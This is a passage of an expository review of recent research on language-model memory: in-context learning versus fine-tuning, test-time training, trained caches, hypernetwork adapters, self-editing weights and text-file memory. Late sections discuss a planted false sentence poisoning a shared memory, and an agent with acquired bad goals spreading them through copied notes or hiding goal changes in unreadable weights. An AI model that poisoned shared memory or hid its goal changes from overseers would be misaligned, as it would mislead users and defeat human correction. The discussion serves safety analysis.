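Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested several in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as training data or as one long prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because the documents repeated facts and very long prompts caused interference. The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives, which it wasn't shown.

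The researchers wrote most of the material in nonsense words so that the model's earlier training would not help it answer. One dataset had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model then chose "glon are less dangerous than femp" over its opposite. Another had 69 syllogisms. After "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", the model had to choose "All troff are yomp" over five other statements about troff and yomp. Without training on this material or having it in context, the model did no better than chance on these tests.

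The most elaborate dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects. The categories nested and inherited properties as they do in the real world, but the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles presented the facts, and the questions covered rephrased facts, reversals and syllogisms. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, so the model had to work out everything else from that.

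| Test | Fine-tuning | Documents in context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near perfect | About as good as context |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Nonsense syllogisms | A little above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Animal hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Above chance | Better | Often better than context |
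| Animal hierarchy, only the parent given | Poor | Hardly better | Still poor |

The score on the celebrities was below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description, and the right answers weren't among them.

In-context learning did not always do better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in the animal hierarchy, probably because other facts in the training data also linked the two terms. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it a link from eagles back to birds. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on some tests, including syllogisms. In a further experiment on an invented mathematical procedure, fine-tuning improved with more examples while in-context learning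 stayed about level, so the advantage of context was clearest when there were few examples. In-context learning also did considerably worse on the celebrities when nonsense replaced their names. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and their invented vocabulary may have hurt performance with both methods.

The last column of the table shows the results of their remedy, data augmentation, which adds altered or derived examples to the training data. A language model first rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. Then, with the whole training set in its context, it wrote out what followed from each document when combined with the others. The researchers added these sentences to the training data and fine-tuned on everything. The original documents already implied every correct addition, so the method introduced no outside information. It uses computation before training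 so that the fine-tuned model needn't draw the inferences later. It raised scores even on questions that only rephrased the original sentences.

The added sentences helped more when each was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when a document states a fact and then restates it, the model can easily predict the restatement from the context. The loss on the restatement would then be small, so the weights would change little.

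### Latent learning

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett reported that rats learned things about a maze that they had no immediate use for, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they were put back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right place. This is called latent learning: learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but may be useful for another.

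In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they learn in their weights. Suppose a training example contains a text x, a task t and the right answer f(x, t). The same text could also serve another task t′, which the model has learned from other examples. They claim that training on the first answer doesn't generally store f(x, t′) in a usable form. With "Plato taught Aristotle" as the text, a model that trains on "Who did Plato teach?" can later answer that question without the text. But it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" only if the text is in its context, even though these answers show that it has both the fact and the skill.

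They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch, so they could control everything the models had seen. In one experiment, the models learned many codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to other symbols. Some documents listed a codebook's entries, and others used the codebook to encode a message. Some codebooks had entries that appeared in the list but never in a message. The models could recite these entries from memory, and could use them to encode messages when the list was in context. They scored close to zero when they had to encode with these entries from memory.

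The researchers then gave a model a document containing the needed information, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model did very well on codebooks and reversals. Irrelevant documents alone hardly helped, and neither did training on more text. In a similar experiment in simulated mazes, an agent was trained to reach 15 of 20 objects and tested on the other five, which it had often passed. Retrieving its earlier episodes helped, but it still did much worse on these five than on the 15 it had been trained to reach.

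The setup favours retrieval because the researchers picked the relevant document themselves, while a real system would need a search program to find it. The model also needed practice in using context. When the researchers removed training documents that contained a fact together with its reverse, accuracy on new reversals fell to about 12 percent, even with the right document retrieved. In-context learning is itself a skill stored in the weights, so this evidence supports using context and weights for different kinds of learning, but it doesn't support abandoning weight learning.

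### Two memory systems in the brain

Psychologists have proposed such a division for brains. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, and the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays some experiences so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually. James McClelland, who helped formulate the theory in 1995, co-authored both 2025 studies by Lampinen's groups.

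The original argument for two systems was that they reduce interference. A fast learner that stores everything in one shared network damages older knowledge, as happened to the budget meeting, so new experiences need a separate place at first. *Latent learning* adds a second possible benefit. A stored episode keeps details that had no use at the time, and recalling it lets the brain apply them to a new task. In a language model, attention to a retrieved document would correspond to the hippocampus, and the weights would correspond to the neocortex. The biological evidence is suggestive but mixed. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impairs latent learning in some animal experiments, but other experiments suggest that some forms don't depend on these areas.

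The same theory can also support a case for more learning in the weights. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), Xu, Dai and Zhang object that most AI agents have only the fast half. These agents keep adding notes to an outside store, but nothing consolidates the notes into general skill, so without them an agent is only as competent as it was on its first day.

Xu and colleagues try to calculate what this costs. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and the agent has to know the result of combining any two. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with frozen weights gets every pair right that is in its notes, and gets a share α of the others right by reasoning from similar examples. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, it needs at least

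n ≥ N (1 − δ − α) / (1 − α)

stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, so if α is 0.5 and the target is 90 percent, the notes must cover 3,960 of them. If the combinations follow a rule, a suitable learner could find it from far fewer examples, because the number it needs depends on the complexity of the rule instead of the number of pairs.

The arithmetic is sound, but its relevance depends on α. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the gap disappears if the model can reach the target by working out the rule from examples in its prompt. The comparison also assumes a learner suited to the rule, and the failures of fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms give reason to doubt that ordinary gradient updates always make a language model such a learner. Still, the proof shows that, for some problems, learning in weights could need far less experience than keeping notes.

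### The reply that training is to blame

Critics can accept all these results and still deny that weights cause the difference. The experiments compare context with only one way of storing knowledge in weights, training the model to predict the next token in a particular set of sentences. Training the same model on other data or with another objective might give it more usable knowledge.

Changing the training objective does help. Masked language models, such as Google's older BERT, learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained BERT on the invented celebrities, stating half the facts in both directions, and it got 86.4 percent of the missing reversals right. Gemma reached 45 percent when each training sentence appeared first with parts hidden and then in full. The improvement depended on what the models had to predict,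 and accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the entity that the reverse question would ask for.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, also show less of the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a one-layer model that learning to fill the gap in "[blank] is B" can strengthen the answer to "B is [blank]". Both tasks use the same weights to link the two words, and the words' positions affect only which tokens the model attends to. In practice, some failures remain. *DiffER* (2026) attributes them partly to hiding single tokens, since a visible "York" makes a hidden "New" easy to guess, and partly to training data that contains too few inverse relations.

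Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse without changing the training objective. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training set. Although these contain no information about who Alice's husband is, a model with a billion weights went from almost no correct reversals to as many as 50 percent. Their proof for a one-layer transformer relies on gradient descent's tendency towards simple solutions. When the model must also map every name to itself, the simplest weights that store "Alice's husband is Bob" make Alice the most likely answer for Bob's wife. The proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors, which is at best roughly true in a real model.

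Another common failure seems to have a similar explanation. A model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can usually repeat that fact, but often can't say who her country's head of state is unless it writes out the steps. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 213 such questions. The model answered 54 percent correctly using facts it already knew, but only 30 percent when fine-tuning had supplied the first fact. Extra training on examples of reasoning made no difference.

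Shi found that the second step of the inference reads the country from the model's middle layers. Fine-tuning had made "Japan" a likely word to output, but inside the model the phrase "her country" still looked more like the old country. Shi therefore added a term to the loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector that the model being trained produces for a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and e is the vector that the original model produces for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Making the two match raised the score to 71 percent without any training on two-step questions. That is higher than the score for knowledge the model already had.

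These results strongly suggest that weights can support flexible inference, but they don't show that weights hold facts the way a prompt does. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that, in the models that had learned to reverse facts, the representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart. They had expected the representations to be similar if the model stored the two as one fact. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell from the step between two facts' representations whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. The models seem to have stored a fact and its reverse separately, although a more complicated link between them remains possible. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between answers that an architecture can represent and answers that a given question will retrieve, and proposes writing each fact in both directions.

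### Facts that nobody has augmented

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether added inferences teach a model to reverse facts that nobody had reversed for it. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about each of two separate hierarchies, both described in nonsense words, and added inferences only for the first. Augmentation improved answers to reversed questions about the first hierarchy, most likely because the added sentences included the reversals being tested. On the second, it did no better than plain fine-tuning.

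This limits how far augmentation supports the reply. It shows that weights can store the answers, but the inferring happened in context beforehand, and someone had to guess which inferences would matter. A firm that trained a model on "The meeting moved to Thursday" would need to add "On Thursday there is a meeting" to the training data, and do the same for each new announcement. The results with identity statements and Shi's loss are better evidence for the reply, because neither method supplies the answers to the test questions.

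Chaudhry and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to reason in writing before answering. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers about the first hierarchy, and the ability carried over to the second. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in its context. It also managed reversals that it could work out by combining other facts.

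When a question could be answered only by reversing a single fact, the model trained on the documents still did much worse than the model with the documents in context. In one successful attempt, it was asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It went through the people it could remember and recalled what each was known for, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist among others, until it reached the diver. Each step went from name to description, the direction it had been trained on. The method fails if the right name never comes up or the model misremembers the description, and accuracy on a first attempt was low. When the method works, it brings facts from the weights into the context, where the model can compare them with the question.

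## Systems that fall between a prompt and a fine-tuned model

The experiments described so far mostly compared a sentence in the prompt with the same sentence in the training data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several systems that fit neither description. Some change a model's weights for the length of one document. Others train a memory that the model later reads as if it were part of the prompt. It is more useful to describe each memory by how it was written, how the model reads it, how long it lasts, and who shares it than to label it "context" or "weights".

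A prompt is a memory that the model accesses through attention for one conversation. Fine-tuning stores memory in weights that every user shares until the developer replaces them. The newer systems combine these properties in other ways.

### Training on a text while reading it

Pretraining compresses an enormous amount of text into a model's weights through next-token prediction. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuing this process on whatever text the user supplies. Its system, TTT-E2E, is a transformer with sliding-window attention, so each token can attend only to roughly the last 8,000 tokens. This keeps the computation per token constant, but the model needs another way to use earlier text. It therefore updates its weights after about every 1,000 tokens, taking a gradient step on its errors in predicting them.

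The step changes only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The window has to be at least as long as a batch of tokens, because the start of a batch must stay in the window until the model has trained on that batch.

Ordinary pretraining is poor preparation for this. It looks for weights that predict well as they are, while TTT-E2E needs weights that predict well after further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore choose the starting weights W₀ to minimise

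L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and Wₜ₋₁ is the weights after updates on all the earlier tokens. The formula is for the simplest version, with one update per token. Since Wₜ₋₁ results from gradient steps that began at W₀, minimising this loss involves taking gradients of gradients. Researchers call this approach meta-learning, or learning to learn. In a small test on a transformer without attention, updates from an ordinary starting point barely helped, but updates from a meta-learned one made the model perform almost as well as one with full attention.

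The largest models in the study had three billion weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention. It was also the only efficient design whose loss stayed below that of full attention throughout the text. Some of this lead can't come from memory, because it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights which will soon change need to suit only the current text, while fixed weights have to suit every possible continuation. The main drawback is slower training, which took 3.4 times as long as for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

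TTT-E2E is very bad at exact retrieval. The researchers hid a pass-key in a long text and asked for it at the end. When the text was 128,000 tokens long, a model with full attention found the pass-key 99 percent of the time, and TTT-E2E found it only 6 percent of the time.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the 8,000-token window | Sliding window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
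| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

The scores for TTT-E2E closely follow the share of the text that the window still covers, and a model with the same window and no updates did just as well. The updates seem to have stored nothing usable about the pass-key. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression leaves out details that look irrelevant, as the pass-key does. A model that read about Thursday's meeting 100,000 tokens ago might have adapted to the memo's subject and style without retaining the day of the meeting.

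Low loss does not guarantee good retrieval in other fast-weight models either. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all the layers of a model share one set of fast weights, which reset between texts. At the larger of two model sizes, this design scored 2.1 points higher on a retrieval benchmark than a version with separate fast weights for each layer, although their losses differed by less than 0.005.

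TTT-E2E needs a model trained for the purpose. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead add updates to a model that already exists and leave its attention alone. They treat the last matrix of the feed-forward networks as fast weights. The model processes a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrix and then changes it:

W ← W + η Σₜ vₜzₜᵀ

The vector zₜ is the input to the matrix at token t and serves as the key. The update is the same sum of values times keys that linear attention uses, but Feng and colleagues build the value vₜ mainly from the tokens that follow, whereas earlier systems built it from the current token. If the text contained "moved to Thursday", the update raises the score of "Thursday" the next time the model reaches a similar point. Feng and colleagues prove for a simplified case that storing the current token would have almost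 no such effect.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model, by giving a modified copy and an unmodified copy the same additional training on 35 billion tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, the updates raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 percent at 128,000. The score fell slightly at 4,000 tokens. These gains are modest, but the model already had access to the whole text through full attention. In a model trained from scratch with sliding-window attention, the score at 8,000 tokens rose from 9.9 to 26.8 percent, so these updates can store some information that the model can retrieve.

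Gradient updates on a text can help even when the model can attend to every token in it. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to score dilution. Attention's shares must sum to one, so a relevant token competes with every other token in the text. If its score is 5 points above that of every other token, it gets a 13 percent share among 1,000 others but only 0.15 percent among 100,000. Bansal and colleagues found that letting the model write out more reasoning soon stopped helping with long texts. A few gradient updates on the text raised Qwen3-4B's average scores on parts of two benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

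In-Place TTT writes the user's document into the same matrices that hold knowledge from pretraining. This memory is temporary only because the software restores the original values when the document ends, which Feng and colleagues do to stop information from leaking into the next document. TTT-E2E also resets to its starting weights, W₀, for each new text.

### Training a memory that attention reads

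A firm that asks many questions about one long contract needs the contract's KV cache every time. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller cache, called a cartridge, to replace it. A cartridge has the same form as the cache of a short prompt, and training starts from the real cache of the document's opening tokens. Gradient descent then adjusts the stored keys and values while the model's weights stay frozen. The server loads the cartridge before each question, and attention reads the trained keys and values as though they came from text, although no text corresponds to them.

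A cartridge trained to predict the document's own words let the model recite the document almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on other kinds of question. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model ask itself questions about short passages of the document and answer them with the passage in view. They then trained the cartridge on these conversations by context distillation.

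Context distillation trains a model to respond without a text as it would with the text. The same model acts as both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the context c. For a question x and an answer y, the training minimises

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

where p gives the teacher's probabilities and p′ gives those of the student, which has the trained memory in place of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose the question is what day the meeting is. The teacher has read the memo and gives "Thursday" 90 percent, while the student gives it 20 percent. If we lump all other answers together, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. The training questions can also include "What is happening on Thursday?", so the method can teach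 reversals that training on the memo alone would miss. It works like the data augmentation described in the previous section, with the model's own answers in context as the target.

Cartridges trained this way worked as well as putting the documents in context, and used 38.6 times less memory on average. One held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model could take in only 128,000 tokens at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues also made two cartridges separately, each from a different company's annual report, and placed one after the other. With both cartridges, the model answered questions that needed both reports better than it did with either one alone. The drawback is that cartridges are slow to make. For a model with eight billion weights, training a good one took about half an hour on eight high-end GPUs, far more computation than processing a prompt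 in the ordinary way.

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) writes a text into memory in one to five gradient steps. The memory is a handful of vectors placed at the start of the input, where word vectors would normally go. The weights stay frozen at this stage, and each step adjusts the memory vectors to help the model reconstruct the text from them. As in TTT-E2E, meta-learning supplies a good starting point.

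In their main test, Kuratov and colleagues gave a small model a list of random key-value pairs, removed the list and asked for one of the values. For comparison, they had another model produce the same number of memory vectors in an ordinary forward pass, a single run through the network without gradients. With eight vectors and 96 pairs, the forward pass gave 12.9 percent accuracy. One gradient step gave 32.6 percent and five gave 88.4, against 98.8 for a transformer that kept its whole KV cache. Reading the list several times didn't reliably help the forward method. The researchers think this is because each pass replaces the memory without any measure of what is missing, whereas the gradient depends on the parts the model still reconstructs badly.

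GradMem is much less developed for ordinary language. With passages of about 40 tokens, GPT-2 answered 54.9 percent of questions correctly from the trained vectors, compared with 64.2 percent when the passage was in its context.

*MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can write with gradients and still retrieve well, unlike TTT-E2E. It attaches small fast-weight networks to the layers of a frozen model and updates them by gradient steps as the model reads. When a question arrives, these networks turn it into extra keys and values for the model's attention. With these networks, a model with half a billion weights found the hidden item in 96 percent of texts with 128,000 tokens. It found the item in 28 percent when the text was in its prompt, but that prompt was four times as long as the model was built to handle. Cho and colleagues trained their system to answer questions,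 while Tandon and colleagues trained TTT-E2E to predict text, which may explain part of the difference in retrieval. Operators can save the updated fast weights for later questions and update them again when new text arrives.

### One network that writes weights for another

Context distillation normally needs separate training for every document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to distill a document in one pass. The target model first processes the document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting vectors from each layer into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. Each chunk of a long document gets its own adapter, and joining these gives an adapter whose capacity grows with the document's length. The adapter modifies the same feed-forward matrix that In-Place TTT updates.

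To train the hypernetwork H, Charakorn and colleagues used context distillation over a very large collection of documents, minimising the average of

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ₊H(c)(y | x) )

where θ is the frozen model and θ + H(c) is the same model with the adapter for document c. Gradients change only the hypernetwork. Once it is good enough, it can write an adapter for a new document without any gradients.

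On questions about short Wikipedia passages, a model with two billion weights scored 82.5 percent as high without the passage in its context as with it. The hypernetwork produced the adapter in less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took over 100 seconds and scored lower, even when another test allowed it more than ten minutes per passage. Distillation beat the hypernetwork only when it trained on the test question itself, which a real system couldn't know beforehand. Charakorn and colleagues think training may have built into the hypernetwork an assumption that every later question will be about the document, which could be a problem when the conversation turns to something else.

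*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter and nothing in its context, the model predicted 84.9 percent of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 points more than without the adapter. The test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, so it measured how well the model could continue a document. The developers have not yet measured how much such adapters help with real tasks.

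### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-weight model edits its own weights without gradients by writing code in a Python session. It can run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to answer the same practice math problems with and without an edit.

In one session, the starting report stated that 80 percent of the model's answers had run out of tokens before finishing, while 96 percent of those that did finish were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't know when to stop. It compared its internal vectors for finished and unfinished answers and, after several edits that made things worse, settled on the difference between the two averages at layer 8. Calling that direction u, it changed two of the layer's matrices by

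W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

which weakens whatever they write along u by 5 percent. Accuracy on the 490 test problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. The gain of 6.6 points came from a different session and a cruder edit, which added 0.5 to one kind of constant in every linear-attention layer. That too reduced the number of unfinished answers. Neither edit stored a fact such as the date of a meeting, so these results are evidence about changing behaviour and say little about remembering information.

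In the second series, the software tested each edit on held-out problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model chose not to submit in five of the first eight sessions. The accuracy of the version in use never fell during those eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so a new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such improvements accumulate.

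Each edit is a short program that a person can read and reverse, which is unusual for a change to weights. The researchers compare it to a commit, a recorded change in a software project. They also want every edited model to be tested for safety as well as performance, then approved by a person before use.

### Writing and reading are separate choices

| System | How the memory is written | How the model reads it | How long it lasts | Who shares it |
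|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Forward pass over the text | Attention | One conversation | That conversation |
| TTT-E2E | Gradient steps on next-token loss | Feed-forward weights | One text, then a reset | Nobody else |
| In-Place TTT | Gradient steps on an inner loss | Feed-forward weights | One document, then a reset | Nobody else |
| GradMem | Gradient steps on memory vectors | Attention | As long as the operator keeps the vectors | Requests that load them |
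| Cartridges | Longer gradient training on keys and values | Attention | As long as the operator keeps the file | Requests that load it |
| Doc-to-LoRA | One forward pass of another network | Adapter weights | As long as the operator keeps the adapter | Requests that use it |
| Self-rewriting | A program by the model itself | The model's own weights | Until someone restores an earlier checkpoint | Everyone using that checkpoint |
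| Fine-tuned model | Gradient training on new data | The model's own weights | Until the developer replaces it | Everyone using that checkpoint |

Gradients can write a memory that attention reads, as in GradMem and Cartridges. A memory in weights can also come from a forward pass, as in Doc-to-LoRA, or from a few lines of code. Knowing how a memory was written therefore doesn't tell us how the model reads it. (Section two showed that a linear layer can be described as a form of attention, but in the table "attention" means the usual softmax operation over separate keys and values.)

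Two of the experiments change one of these properties and hold the other fixed. Kuratov and colleagues wrote to eight vectors that attention reads, using either gradient steps or a forward pass, and the choice greatly affected how many pairs fitted. Eyuboglu and colleagues used gradient training on the same kind of material and stored the result either as keys and values or as a LoRA adapter. At about 0.6 gigabytes, the keys and values scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter on translation from Kalamang. Charakorn and colleagues found that their hypernetwork could learn to produce a compressed KV cache instead of an adapter.

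### What matters for control

Suppose someone adds a false sentence to a company document, saying that a meeting has moved to Friday. If a model with TTT-E2E reads the document, gradient updates may write the error into its weights, but the error affects only one conversation and disappears at the next reset. If the company has made a cartridge from the document, the model's weights stay the same, but every employee whose request loads the cartridge may get the wrong day until someone notices and trains a new one. A rule that applied only to systems that change their weights would cover TTT-E2E but not the cartridge, even though the cartridge can do more damage.

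An operator deciding how closely to supervise a memory should therefore first consider how long it lasts and who shares it. The longer a memory lasts, the more likely it is that someone will need to correct or delete it. If several people share it, a mistake can affect all of them, and one person's private information can appear in another person's answers.

Operators usually choose how long a memory lasts and who shares it. They can reserve a cartridge for one employee or load it for the whole firm. A company's standing instructions sit in the context of every conversation, sometimes for months, so even a prompt can hold something lasting and widely shared. If an operator removed the reset from In-Place TTT, its updates would build up from one document to the next. This could be useful, since Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a robot that learned from its video stream,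 in which leaving out the reset led to a much larger improvement. Keeping memories private requires the server to store a separate copy of the changing weights for each text in progress. In a version of TTT-E2E with 760 million weights, that copy has 88 million numbers.

The best objection to this ranking is that how a model reads a memory limits what people can do when the memory goes wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their two kinds of trained memory on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to the document. When the memory took up about a gigabyte, the model scored 54.3 percent with the document stored in keys and values and 45.3 percent with it stored in a LoRA adapter. So two memories with the same lifetime and the same users can differ considerably in locality, meaning how little they affect unrelated answers. Charakorn and colleagues suggest writing a company's standing safety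 instructions into weights so that the model doesn't have to process them each time. The instructions would reach the same users for just as long, but staff could no longer read them to check them.

This objection is strong for memories that are both lasting and shared, and an operator should care a lot about how those are stored. It is weaker for a memory that disappears after one conversation, because nothing remains to repair. The evidence on locality is also limited to small models, and the difference depended on the size of the memory. At 0.15 gigabytes, the model scored 54.7 percent with either kind of memory. Keys and values don't guarantee easy repair either. An operator can remove a whole document by no longer loading its cartridge, but the false sentence about Friday has no separate entry in the cartridge, so removing only that sentence would probably mean correcting the document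 and training the cartridge again.

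## The case for storing new memory as text

If the false sentence about Friday were in a text file, someone could simply delete it. Some people, including AI safety researchers and people at companies that sell memory software, think this is reason enough to store whatever a model learns after release as text. Assistants mostly do this already, but both groups want text memory to do far more than keep track of details like a user's holiday plans.

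### Weights plus context

Letta, a company that sells software for agents with long-term memory, describes an agent as the combination of a model's weights and its context. Two copies of one model can behave like different agents if they have different instructions, documents and histories, so changing the context changes the agent. Research on continual learning has traditionally updated the weights after each task. Letta proposes keeping the weights fixed and rewriting the context, which it calls learning in token space.

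The case for text rests partly on the poor record of updating weights. Researchers have studied continual weight updates since the late 1980s, yet Letta could name only one notable product that learns this way, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. That model improves for all its users together and doesn't learn from any one person's experience. A company that trained shared weights on everyone's conversations would risk leaking one user's private information to another.

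When an agent stores what it learns as text, people can read it and see where the agent went wrong. They can also move the notes to another company's model or a later one, which they can't do with a weight update. If a change makes the agent worse, they can delete a note or go back to an earlier version. Letta says that doing the same with weights is impractical because modern models are too large to copy for every update. That is true of whole models, but operators can easily keep many versions of an adapter or a cartridge. However, people can read the difference between two versions only when the memory is text.

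Letta expects agents to eventually train some of their notes into weights, because long contexts take a lot of compute to process. The text would remain the main copy, since it would outlast any single model. Letta has a commercial interest in this view because it sells memory, not models.

### A note and its revision

Letta's *MemFS* describes a system in which an agent's memory is a folder of plain text files, each with a short description at the top. Files in one subfolder load into the context at every turn. The agent sees the rest only as an outline of the folder and opens a file when it looks relevant. Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes to code, records every edit.

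A note about the two meetings from the earlier example might look like this:

```
---
description: "Dates of the monthly meetings"
---
Budget meeting: the 3rd.
Staff meeting: the 5th.
```

Suppose an email says that the staff meeting has moved to the 6th. The agent rewrites the last line and saves the file with a message such as "Staff meeting moved, see office email of 2 June". Git can then display the difference between the versions, marking the old line with a minus and the new one with a plus:

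```
  Budget meeting: the 3rd.
- Staff meeting: the 5th.
+ Staff meeting: the 6th.
```

The line for the budget meeting hasn't changed. In the two-weight layer, the same correction takes a gradient step on an error of 1, which moves the weights from (4.92, 2.56) to (5.52, 3.36). The layer then correctly returns 6 for the staff meeting, but its answer for the budget meeting, already wrong at 4.92, rises to 5.52.

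Notes accumulate, so these systems also consolidate them. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a background process that reviews recent conversations and saves what seems important. A second process splits long files and merges duplicates, aiming for 15 to 25 focused files. Several agents can work on separate copies of the memory at once and merge their edits through git. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar scheduled process, called dreaming, which looks across many sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes. Customers can let it rewrite the memory automatically or review the changes first.

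Consolidation can make notes worse. In a later statement, Letta concedes that notes written by today's general-purpose models become generic and lose detail after repeated rewriting, and that some are too specific to be useful for other tasks. It proposes training specialised models to write notes, rewarding them based on how well agents do on later tasks.

### The safety case

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar position from a different concern. An agent that learns after release may no longer be the agent its developer tested. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compares updates by whether people can read them and how far they can move the agent from the tested checkpoint. It describes the risks as much more severe when updates are both unreadable and unlimited. In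 that case, nobody could find a change in the agent's goals by reading a file, or simply remove the memories that caused it.

The series favors future agents that resemble Claude Code. They would store memories in natural language and write them only through explicit tool calls (requests to the surrounding software), which an overseer can see. They would reason in writing when they use a memory, and people could edit any stored memory. A safety filter could then check what an agent had stored as well as what it had been shown.

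The series also argues that adopting text early would make it harder to switch to weights later. Developers would build tools that expect text, find ways for agents to share notes, and rely on the notes for debugging. A method that stored memory in weights would have to be good enough to justify giving all that up. I find this plausible, but by the same reasoning, weight memory would be hard to replace if companies such as Engram established it first.

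The series concedes that there is a strong case that some learning needs weight updates, because models handle a lot of interrelated complexity badly when it is all in their context. Agents limited to text might therefore lose out to competitors. The series also concedes that text files are easy to copy, so an agent that had acquired bad goals could pass them on by placing its files in a new agent's context, without stealing any weights. It still describes unreadable memory shared among many agents as the greater danger.

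### How long the context lasts

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, is more optimistic about text. It argues that short notes kept permanently in the context, plus detailed documentation that the model can look up, could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a better model may be available that can compress the notes. With a tenth as many notes, the space would last 500 days.

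The post uses invented numbers to show how much room there is. But notes that fit in the window can still be hard to use, and Letta itself warns that reasoning can deteriorate before the window is full.

### Raw history against written notes

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents with frozen weights improve with experience. Their six tasks included querying an unfamiliar database and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each was a series of problems with hidden patterns that an agent could discover early and use later. They measured

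gain = (r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r is the system's average reward with its earlier experience available, r₀ is its reward when it starts every problem afresh, and r_max is the highest possible reward. The best gain was 25.4 percent, and it came from simply leaving the whole history in the context of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model gained 18.2 percent when it kept a notepad.

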